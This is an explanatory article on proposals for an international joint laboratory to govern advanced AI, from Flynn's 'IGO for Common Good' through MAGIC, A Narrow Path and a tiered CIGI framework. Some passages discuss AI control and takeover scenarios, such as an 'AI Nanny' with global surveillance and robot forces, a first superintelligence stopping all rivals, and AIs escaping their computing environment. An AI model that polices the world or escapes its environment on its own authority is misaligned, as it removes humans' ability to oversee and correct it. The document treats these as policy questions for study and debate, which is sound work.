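# An international research organisation for the common good as a route to governing advanced AI

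## What a joint AI laboratory would be, and what problem it is meant to solve

A joint AI laboratory is an organisation in which several states together build or study advanced artificial intelligence. None yet works at the frontier, meaning on the most capable AI models of the time or their successors. Companies, most of them American, do that work in competition with one another and with rivals in China. Over the past decade or so, a number of researchers and officials have proposed that states do it together instead, in a body that works for everyone's benefit. One early version, the "IGO for Common Good", is usually attributed to Carrick Flynn, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The popular label for such a body is "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics organisation, but people use it to mean quite different things.

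Supporters of a joint laboratory worry about a race in which each developer has a reason to give up safety to be first. They reason that if the main competitors worked inside one organisation, none of them would need to be first. Most of the dispute is about whether that is true and whether the competitors would ever agree to join.

### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a future AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either, so two people can look at the same model and disagree about how far off AGI or superintelligence is.

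Developers create today's AI models through training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the ingredients as data, algorithms and compute, plus the people who combine them. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. During training, thousands of these chips process a very large body of text, images or other data, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they have enough chips.

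Nearly every argument about a joint laboratory reflects the fact that chips are easier to control than weights, data and algorithms, which can be copied like any other file. Chips are physical objects, a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them, and a large training run needs a data centre that draws so much power that it is hard to hide. A laboratory run by governments would therefore need about as many chips as the biggest companies have before it could do frontier work, and would then have to protect the weights of the models it trained. Governments that wanted to stop others from building advanced AI would target the supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues list a "joint AI megaproject" among the things policymakers could do with compute, but say they disagree widely among themselves about which items on the list, if any, are desirable.

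### How an intergovernmental organisation works

Several of the designs would make the laboratory an intergovernmental organisation (IGO), a body that states set up by treaty, with its own legal personality, budget and governing council. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) require only that an organisation be established by a treaty or similar instrument under international law and have its own legal personality. Legal personality lets it sign contracts, own buildings and answer for its wrongs separately from its members. The definition also allows members that are not states, which could matter because companies have so much of the expertise in AI.

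CERN is the example people usually cite. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. CERN now has 25 members, according to its *Our Member States*, all European except Israel, and eleven associate members, including India, Pakistan, Brazil and Ukraine. The United States is not a member but has observer status for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine, and for its planned upgrade. China has a co-operation agreement.

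The members govern through a council. Each state sends two delegates, one from its government and one to speak for its scientists, and each state has one vote whatever it pays. The rules in the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) get stricter as the stakes go up:

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Simple majority of the states voting |
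| Budget of a research programme | Two-thirds of the states voting |
| Appointing or dismissing a director-general | Two-thirds of all members |
| Admitting a new member | Every member |
| Changing the convention | Written acceptance from every member |

In practice the council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, so the formal thresholds matter less than they seem to.

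CERN's members fund it on a scale based on national income, which the council revises every three years. Greece, one of the smaller contributors, owes about 12.4 million Swiss francs for 2026, according to *Fact Check*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. A state whose arrears exceed two years' dues loses its vote. Any member may leave by giving notice, and its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own. CERN also has agreements with its members on privileges and immunities, which are legal protections (from local courts or taxes, for instance) that keep a host country from pressuring an international body on its territory.

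It is unclear how much of the CERN model would carry over to AI. CERN's convention confines it to pure research in particle physics, keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results. Companies were not selling what CERN produces and militaries were not seeking it, whereas advanced AI has both commercial and military customers.

### Studying, inspecting, building

A joint AI laboratory would be an international organisation in which governments build AI together. Governments could instead set up a body that only studies AI and reports on it, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. They could also set up one that only writes rules and inspects whether countries and companies keep them, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

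Most diplomacy so far has focused on reports and rules. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Within a year the search for one big institution had faded, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The paper predicted a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead, partly because treaties are slow and because some kinds of co-operation need every country to take part while others work only among a few like-minded ones.

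The idea of an inspectorate has since come back. In July 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about how large a role the US government should play. In September leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) counts more than 30 countries behind the call, led by Finland and Norway. The proposed institution would set standards, help with verification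 (how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it) and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but the document does not call for a laboratory.

Komaitis supports the testing but is sceptical of the institution. A few companies control much of the compute, money and expertise, and governments risk depending on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. Supporters of a joint laboratory could argue that this strengthens their case, since a government that helps build frontier models learns how they work. Komaitis would rather build expertise in many places and connect it, as happened with the Internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, regional registries manage numbers such as IP addresses, and no single body has authority over the whole.

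The jobs also overlap. A laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced AI would need inspectors to check that nobody else was building it. An inspectorate needs people who understand frontier models well enough to test them, and people mostly gain that understanding by working on such models.

### Why competitors may cut safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. Suppose some extra months of testing would cost a company €100 million and prevent an expected €1 billion in damage, of which the company itself would have borne €50 million. The testing is worth far more to the world than it costs, but it would leave the company €50 million worse off, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will skip it. Within one country, the law can change that incentive by making the company pay for the harm it does. This is much harder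 across borders, because people can use or misuse a model in countries that had no say in how its developer tested it, and a government that imposes strict tests at home gets little protection from a careless laboratory abroad.

The benefits of safety work spread in the same way, which makes it look like a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare it with more familiar goods in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owner can keep others out and each barrel can be used only once. Satellite networks can exclude people but do not run down with use. Ocean fish stocks do run down, and it is hard to exclude anyone from them. Nobody can be excluded from a stable climate, and enjoying it does not use it up. Blomquist and colleagues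 ask whether AI safety is the same kind of good. If it is, then as with other public goods, each company or country can enjoy the safety that others pay for, so each spends less on it than it should.

Free riding can occur without rivalry. A race adds a second pressure, because time spent on testing also lets a competitor take the lead. Two evenly matched developers might both prefer that both test thoroughly. But each has to consider that the other may skip the tests, and if being first is valuable enough, both skip them. Researchers have since put this reasoning into formal models. Between great powers, the prize includes military and economic strength, and no court or regulator has authority over both. The United States faced this problem in 1946 when it proposed international control of atomic energy, in what became known as the Baruch Plan, but the proposal did not solve it.

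A joint laboratory is meant to reduce both pressures. In the invented example, if its members were countries that would together suffer half of the €1 billion in damage, they would weigh €500 million against the €100 million cost of testing, and they would test. They also wouldn't be racing each other. But they might still hurry if they thought a competitor outside the laboratory was close behind.

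These arguments are theoretical, and Blomquist and colleagues say only that markets *may* under-provide AI safety. They also note that a state with enough at stake may find it worthwhile to pay for safety by itself, whatever other states do, which would benefit everyone else without a joint body. However, they caution that powers making separate decisions can still drive one another to race. Any laboratory that shared its safety research with the world would also risk spreading capabilities, because some safety measures make models more capable.

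### Who builds advanced AI at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Europe is further back. France's Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or China's DeepSeek, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, Associated Press, 2026). In late November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to close the gap, according to *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (Euronews, 2026).

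The leading companies hold stronger models than they have released. From early April 2026, for example, only a strictly limited circle had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous to release, then opened one of the same class to everyone in June. The public version, Fable, came with unusual limits on its use. Anthropic held a product back for about two months despite heavy competition, so the pressure to be first does not always win. But no international body had a say in when that restriction ended.

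The closest existing equivalent to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), refers to "sovereign" AI research. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will work on frontier models and is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, with total initial funding of over €1 billion. EFAI is partly meant to reduce Europe's reliance on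 American and Chinese providers. That is a reasonable aim, but it adds another competitor to the race that proposals for a common laboratory are meant to end.

People who worry about an AI race disagree about what kind of joint laboratory to create, or whether to create one at all. Some want a single global laboratory with the exclusive legal right to build AI above an agreed level. Others want a coalition of democracies, including the United States, to build it. A more modest plan would give states a shared laboratory that works alongside companies rather than replacing them. Some critics want governments to agree on limits to AI development without creating a joint laboratory. Others would leave development to companies and let people around the world own shares in them.

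## Carrick Flynn's proposal and the ideas around it, 2014 to 2019

People credit Carrick Flynn with the idea of an "IGO for Common Good", but the proposal is only a few lines long. States would coordinate to create an intergovernmental organisation that would develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Because it worked for the common good, it might be less secretive than companies and national programmes. Flynn does not seem to have published a longer version that covers which states would join, who would pay or how the members would make decisions.

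Flynn was the founding assistant director of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Flynn described AI policy as a "pre-paradigmatic" field, one whose researchers still had to work out its basic concepts and questions. Flynn's talk *AI governance landscape* (2018) covered the state of the field. The abstract that circulates with the talk, which an AI system generated, mentions coordination, less racing and a role for more stakeholders, but no international organisation.

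### A reconstruction of the argument

Flynn left only an outline, so any account of the reasoning behind it is a reconstruction. A plausible one starts with what states would have to agree on. Founding a laboratory would be the easier part. Members would also have to settle who runs it and how to share what it produces, and probably limit rival programmes at home. Without those limits, a state could join and use the laboratory's research to speed up its own project.

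Companies hide their methods to protect their revenue, and governments hide theirs to keep an advantage over other governments. An organisation that meant to share the benefits anyway would lose less by sharing knowledge, and if its main rivals were members, it would have fewer people to hide from. It might also gain from being open. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report of a 2018 strategy meeting, point out that other powers have a growing incentive to stop any developer that seems close to AGI. The developer can promise that its system is safe and meant for everyone, but it would struggle to prove this. Letting those powers inspect its work is one of the few ways to make the promise believable.

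This reasoning doesn't cover secrets that protect the public rather than an advantage. If a model could help someone build a weapon, its weights are dangerous whoever trained it, and a laboratory that works for humanity has as much reason to keep them secret as a company does. A strong competitor outside the laboratory would also give it an advantage to protect, so the hope for openness depends on rivals joining.

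### The common good principle

The phrase "common good" was already in use at Flynn's institute. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded it, proposed a common good principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), under which nobody should develop superintelligence except for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book's pages on collaboration, Bostrom thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most from it. But few people yet took the project seriously, so spreading a principle was perhaps as much collaboration as anyone could hope for at that stage.

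Whatever makes governments take AI seriously also tends to show them who is ahead. By late 2026 governments take it very seriously and can see that American companies lead, so most of the uncertainty about who would lead, which was supposed to make agreement easier, has gone.

The principle also leaves open who should build advanced AI, since a company or a single government could commit to it. Bostrom has since developed a model in which companies continue to build AI and people around the world hold shares in them.

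Bostrom's view on secrecy was close to the opposite of Flynn's. He wrote that an international project might deserve security so tight that it was barely feasible, such as near-total isolation from the outside world. The two positions are compatible only if the laboratory is open about some things, such as its aims and safety tests, and secretive about others, such as how to build its systems. Flynn's outline doesn't make this distinction.

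Miles Brundage, another researcher, agreed with much of what Bostrom said about collaboration but objected that many of the proposals assume low "recalcitrance", Bostrom's term for how strongly an AI system resists further improvement. If recalcitrance is low, a small lead can quickly become overwhelming, so it matters enormously which developer is first. If it is high, several developers may stay close together for years, which weakens the case for a single project. The AI researcher Goertzel (2015), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation, perhaps even for restricting advanced AI work to a small group of government-approved researchers.

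### What Flynn and two colleagues wanted from any plan

Flynn's fullest published thinking on these questions is in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), a paper he wrote with Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They list qualities that any good plan should have, which they call desiderata. They don't propose a laboratory, and they leave concrete plans to later research.

Bostrom and colleagues wanted a list that people with very different politics could accept, so they asked how superintelligence should shift a person's views from wherever those views start. Suppose X is the weight someone already gives to a goal such as economic equality, and Y is the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. They look for a function f that turns X into the weight the same person should give the goal under Y. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount, so egalitarians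 and libertarians move in the same direction from different starting points. The method fails if every ideology needs its own correction, because f would then only list a separate answer for each one. Bostrom and colleagues argue that some patterns do hold across ideologies. If they are right, those patterns would be a sensible starting point for a treaty, since the governments negotiating it would share few other values.

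The desideratum closest to Flynn's proposal is universal benefit. If someone built superintelligence, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk. She never agreed to that risk, so fairness requires that she also get a share of any gains. This is a good argument for spreading the benefits, but it doesn't show that states must build the AI together, since a tax on the companies could also pay for her share.

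A second argument comes from uncertainty about who will win. Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so before the winner is known they would do well to agree to split the prize, much as people buy insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so a person who prefers the first is averse to risk. It is less clear that governments feel this way. A leader who expects to win may see little reason to agree to a split.

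They also ask for "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small positive number. To give everyone $40,000 a year using 5% of the world's income, with the population of 2018, the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017, or about six doublings. That would be enormous by historical standards, but superintelligence might make it possible. In such a rich world it would matter little whether those in control gave away 1% or 10%, as long as they gave something. One way to make that more likely is to let many actors with different values shape the future, which favours a joint project. Another is to make sure that whoever ends up with overwhelming power, which could be a single country or company, is at least slightly generous.

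Other items on the list affect how such an organisation would have to work. Safety techniques should be good and affordable, and conditions should encourage developers to use them. Progress should also be reasonably fast, partly because people alive today would like to enjoy the results, which might include much longer lives. A laboratory that was safe but took many decades would therefore do badly on this criterion. The people in charge need enough technical understanding to judge experts' arguments rather than just choose which expert to trust. Having scientific delegates, as CERN does, would partly meet this need.

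Speed is the hardest requirement for an intergovernmental organisation to meet. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to agree and implement global arrangements much faster than states usually negotiate and ratify treaties, and to be able to change constitutions quickly. CERN's convention would not meet this requirement, because every member must consent to a change. Alternatively, they suggest slowing the technology down until slower institutions can keep up. A joint laboratory could do that only if nobody outside it was moving faster.

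The paper also asks for "conditional stabilisation", meaning that someone should be able to use drastic means to prevent a catastrophe that failed coordination was about to cause. These means could include intensive global surveillance or a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A joint laboratory with the most powerful AI in the world might be able to intervene in this way. People who fear concentrated power will see this as a reason not to build one, and the paper also asks for a path that avoids unnecessary concentration of wealth and influence.

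In a 2017 talk, Dafoe asked which voting rules should govern an organisation that decides how to test and deploy superintelligence, and said that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were asking similar questions about control. Flynn's outline has no answer to Dafoe's question.

### The 2017 workshop

On 10 August 2017 Flynn was one of 22 people at a workshop on AGI and policy in San Francisco. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with emerging technologies, hosted the workshop, and the guests included people from OpenAI, Google Brain and several safety institutes. Duettmann (2017) wrote up the discussion in *Artificial General Intelligence*, mostly without recording who said what. The account does not attribute a plan for an international organisation to Flynn, but it shows which objections such a plan would have met at the workshop.

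The participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years, though many put a good deal of probability on less than 25. They also disagreed about whether the world would be safer with one serious AGI project or several, and reached no consensus. Those who preferred several pointed to the history of totalitarian regimes and the value of checks and balances. Others replied that rivals with conflicting goals might be tempted to attack each other whenever one gained a brief technical advantage. A single project with a large lead could slow down for safety and still stay ahead, but other powers might threaten it, possibly with nuclear weapons. A joint laboratory is an attempt to gain the same freedom to slow down without putting any one country in the lead. Whether it could do so depends on how many of the likely challengers belong to it.

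Five routes to cooperation came up:

- Developers might trade data and grow more cooperative as they did so. But the data already free on the internet might be enough to build AGI.
- States could sort AI systems into permitted and forbidden levels, with self-improving systems in the forbidden class. Inspectors can watch hardware fairly easily, but software is much harder.
- A global council could represent everyone affected. Duettmann credits this idea to Altman and others and cites the paper that Flynn co-wrote. The worry was that, as at the United Nations, resolutions would lack force.
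- Smart contracts, which are agreements that a computer program carries out automatically, could punish cheats, for example by releasing a cheating state's national secrets. A bug or a hacker could also set off the punishment.
- People could stop describing AI as a race and present it as a common good, in the spirit of CERN or the international fusion project ITER.

The phrase "CERN for AI" appears in the last of these, where it refers mainly to a change of language and motivation. Duettmann thought this could help but would not be enough, because the incentives to cheat and move first are so strong. Another obstacle was the "unilateralist's curse". When many actors, such as laboratories, can each take a risky step alone, the one most optimistic about it will tend to go first, even if nearly everyone else thinks the step is a mistake.

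At Foresight's next meeting, in 2018, participants compared AGI with earlier races. Duettmann and colleagues suggested that the International Space Station attracted partners because a joint project can outspend anyone who stays outside it. They thought it unlikely, but possible, that even small groups could afford to build AGI, which would leave less reason to join a coalition. They also doubted that anyone could reliably monitor all the developers. Both worries look weaker now that frontier training needs so many chips and such large data centres. These requirements make pooling money more attractive to middle-sized countries and verification easier to imagine, but they do much less to attract the United States, whose companies already have the chips.

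In 2019 the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh described the ideal, in a set of slides titled *AGI*, as a "globally cooperative venture", with people around the world convinced that they would share in the benefits. The slides list topics still to work out, including models for a joint AGI project and what would be "good enough" if the ideal was out of reach.

### The AI Nanny and the "AI CERN"

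Some of Flynn's contemporaries had far more ambitious ideas about what a common project should produce. Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would keep the planet under control while humanity worked out how to build something greater safely. It would have an explicit set of goals, connections to surveillance systems worldwide and command of a huge force of robots. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the nanny safe would mean solving almost every problem in making a self-improving AI safe. If so, the nanny would give humanity very little extra time, because most of the safety work would have to be done before anyone could trust it.

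In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) argued for a weaker version of the AI nanny. It would get its power from vast stores of data and would be designed so that it could not easily improve itself. They also expected its huge size to stop it from leaking onto the internet. That safeguard now looks weak, because a thief can copy the weights of even a very large model.

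Their main contribution was a classification. A local solution makes one AI system safe. A global solution deals with every AI system that anyone might build, and most safety proposals, they argued, were only local. They sorted global solutions into four groups, largely by how many powerful AIs the world ends up with:

| Group | How it is meant to keep the world safe |
|---|---|
| No AI | States ban or otherwise prevent advanced AI |
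| One AI | The first superintelligent AI stops anyone from creating others |
| Many AIs | A network of AIs keeps any single one from taking over |
| Humans inside AI | People augment themselves or become part of the AI |

Turchin and colleagues place an "AI CERN" under "One AI", among the cases where collective effort produces the first powerful system. They define it as an international collaboration that builds an AI Nanny. This goes well beyond Flynn's outline, in which the organisation develops AI for everyone, with no mention of the AI then policing the world. In the same discussion, they mention the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's call for something like CERN for AI, and compare it with the Baruch Plan of 1946 and with very expensive international projects such as the Human Genome Project.

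Turchin and colleagues see some advantages in gathering the best researchers in one place. A project that is years ahead can spend some of that time on safety, and the first big effort may be the most careful. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, studied whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Turchin and colleagues consider later programmes more reckless, citing a Soviet test over the country's own troops. But a few nuclear programmes are weak evidence for a general rule, and the argument supports a national project as well as an international one. An international project does better on the risk of war. Turchin and colleagues warn that if one country set out to build an AI that would shut down everyone else's, other countries might see this as an act of war and even launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Those countries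 would have less to fear from a project they helped to run.

Turchin and colleagues doubted that states would agree to it. They thought an AI Nanny might need a united world government, which was unlikely to come about peacefully under the conditions of 2019. A UN agency with the power to shut down AI laboratories by force would amount to much the same thing, and almost nobody would support it on theoretical grounds alone. Most countries might hand some of their sovereignty to the UN after a visible disaster, such as a computer virus with learning abilities that hacked hundreds of aircraft and crashed them into nuclear power plants, or a spectacular failure of a self-improving AI. Even the warning signs could cause trouble, because nobody had agreed on what would count as a credible alarm. Turchin and colleagues also feared that the opportunity for a joint project was passing, because large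 companies already had their own projects, hardware was plentiful and much of the research was openly published.

This was a conjecture about a very demanding kind of agreement, and Flynn's organisation might need a less demanding one. In September 2026, 21 countries called for mandatory testing, which showed that governments will discuss limited steps, but none of them offered to give up a national AI programme.

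### Which of Flynn's claims can be tested

Flynn's outline relies on the value judgement that AI ought to serve everyone. It also relies on two empirical claims: that states can coordinate well enough to run an international research organisation, and that this organisation would need less secrecy than its rivals.

The claim about coordination is too easy to satisfy if any joint laboratory counts. CERN has lasted for more than 70 years, and European governments have just launched EFAI, but neither required its members to bring in the rivals they most feared losing to. A better test is whether the countries with the strongest AI programmes would put those programmes under common control, and keep to the deal once one of them thought it could win alone. Turchin and colleagues' version is easier to prove wrong, because a serious agreement reached without a disaster would count directly against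 it.

The claim about secrecy has to be split into parts before anyone can test it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about science, source code, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate matters, and a joint laboratory could be open about some and closed about others. CERN's openness is weak evidence about AI because its physics has little commercial or military value. International bodies that handle knowledge other people want to steal or misuse are a better comparison. If they are as closed as national programmes doing similar work, Flynn was probably wrong about secrecy. If they are open about their aims and safety methods but guard the technology itself, Flynn and Bostrom were both partly right.

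## The case for one world laboratory with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI

A joint laboratory that worked alongside companies would still be in a race with them. Some supporters conclude that everyone else must be banned from building the most advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory with the exclusive right to build AI above an agreed level. Member states would forbid anyone else to build it.

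Hausenloy and colleagues' best argument is that safe AI would probably lose in an open market. Today's leading models are "black boxes", meaning that even their developers mostly don't understand how they work inside. Hausenloy and colleagues want designs with known limits, but they expect these to be less capable, a drawback sometimes called a "safety tax". They concede that none of the safer designs they mention could compete with a black box that had more compute. A careful laboratory would therefore lose customers and money to less careful companies, unless the law stopped those companies. They compare this with unleaded petrol, which was less competitive at first and took over because governments phased out leaded petrol.

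Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that inspecting a finished model may be too late, because an AI system could improve rapidly during training. Governments likewise control biological weapons before anyone has made them. They conclude that overseers must be able to stop a training run partway through, and that this requires all such work to happen in one place. The argument for a single site is weaker than the argument for being able to stop a run, since an inspector in a company's data centre could also do that.

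Voluntary promises do not solve the problem either, Miotti (2023) argues in *Taking control*, a set of recommendations for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. Some AI companies had begun to adopt "responsible scaling policies", under which they test their models for dangerous abilities as they build larger ones. Miotti objects that these policies let a company abandon its own limits if it decides that a competitor is being too reckless. Each company makes that judgement for itself, so the promises are least reliable when competition is most intense.

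### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC four defining properties: it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

Exclusivity would depend on a limit on training compute. Nobody outside MAGIC could use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, to train a model. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a lower threshold, above which national regulators would audit developers and require reports. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

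To enforce the limit, each member state would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse any training run above it. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new monitoring within a country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. Members would also check on one another. Over time they would keep a directory of advanced chips and cut off exports of the chips, their designs and the machines that make them. The export controls would apply to countries outside the agreement and to members that broke it.

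Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and look for versions they could prove safe. They would build more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there was little empirical evidence for the safer designs, so MAGIC might hold a monopoly for years without building anything new. They also warn that a method that let a small black-box model match a large one would make the largest models even more powerful if it leaked. Staff would therefore have to vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

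Security would be extreme, with no internet connection at the site. Scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" and work in separate compartments. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not take similar jobs after they left. This is close to the opposite of Flynn's hope that an organisation for the common good would be less secretive. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that large projects can keep secrets, but Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the bomb. They suggest Singapore as a possible location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which might produce more varied research but would be harder to secure.

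Powerful states such as the United States and China could lead the project, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to observe the ban, but joining would not give a state access to the laboratory. Only a few researchers would do the most advanced work. They would be chosen for their expertise, screened for security risks and conflicts of interest, and drawn from many countries if possible.

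Most members would get a share of the results. The first results would probably be scientific, like those from AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such knowledge costs almost nothing to copy, so every member could have it. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, they could automate a large part of the economy, and members would have to divide the income. That is much harder than sharing knowledge, because money paid to one country is not available to another. Hausenloy and colleagues call for an equitable division but offer no formula.

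They also leave aside whether states would agree to any of this and what laws it would require. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing national bans, which could grow into a treaty. Miotti (2023) drafted such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would come into force after only two states had ratified it, so the first members might have to stop while everyone else carried on. *Taking control* gives a timetable in which most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months of the UK summit, but none did.

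### Which assumptions have aged

The limit of 10^24 FLOP now looks very low. Miotti described it as roughly the size of ChatGPT, and outside estimates put GPT-4 about twenty times above it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, and it then imposes duties on the developer rather than a ban. Miotti's treaty would also prohibit the possession and use of systems above the limit. In 2023 this would mostly have prevented future products, but by late 2026 it would also take away models that people use at work every day. It could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

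A fixed limit also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and said that MAGIC should lower the limit over time, but it might have to fall quickly. If developers need three times less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, which is in line with common estimates, they would need 27 times less after three years. Fewer than 40 H100s could then do in a month what had once taken 1,000. Far more organisations could assemble 40 H100s than could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could do the latter.

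A limit on training runs also does not cover the compute that developers now use after training, when they improve results by running a finished model for longer on each problem. Many commercial models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues had reassured readers that models below the limit took "supervised actions, not autonomous ones".

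Relying on cloud companies to report on AI developers was optimistic even in 2023. Google sells cloud computing and trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to report on itself. Meta also has its own large data centres.

The assumption that compute would stay concentrated has held up much better. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The American and Chinese governments could therefore place a limit on about 90% of it. But the ban would need both to sign, and the concentration of compute doesn't guarantee that they would.

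### What later designs change

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, puts much more weight on the ban. Its lead author was again Miotti, who by then headed the campaign group Control AI. In the first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions to keep rivalry from breaking the agreement. In the third, humanity would lay the scientific foundations for very powerful AI under human control. The plan includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD, but the prohibition is meant to be working long before anyone builds such AI.

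The plan's prohibitions also go beyond compute. They cover AI systems that can break out of their computing environment and systems that improve other AIs at machine speed, with separate licences for training, compute and applications. These rules address some of the problems of a fixed compute limit but create new ones. The rule on AIs improving other AIs applies to what the plan calls "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by human programmers. Its authors told readers that this would leave most software alone, but one reader replied that it would cover nearly every useful modern AI system, including ChatGPT. That seems right, and developers now use such systems throughout their research, so the rule would disrupt ordinary work at every leading company.

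Another reader suggested that GUARD win over the industry by selling shares and subscriptions. This might help, but investors would give the laboratory a commercial reason to release models early even if it had no competitors.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), would base the exclusive right on risk. States would first sign a broad convention on aims and principles, then add protocols on particular subjects. The protocol on safety would divide AI systems into four tiers:

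| Risk to global public safety | Who could build the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common global standards |
| Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards exist |

The main difference from a simple monopoly is the last tier, where the ban would apply to the laboratory too. A scientific commission would assess the risks, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance. The laboratory could train a system in its reserved tier only if the agency recommended it, the council approved and the expected benefits to the world justified it.

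The size of the laboratory's monopoly would depend on how the technology developed. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few or no systems would be reserved for the joint laboratory. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it reliably, many systems would be reserved for it, and it would not build the most powerful ones. This flexibility is attractive, but it relies on measurements that nobody can yet make well. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 a year. No comparable calculation exists for an AI system that nobody has built. They suggest acting on the most cautious reasonable estimates, and the commission would probably have to use compute as a rough guide, as MAGIC does. They also acknowledge that they have not worked out how to persuade states to join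 or how to verify and enforce the rules.

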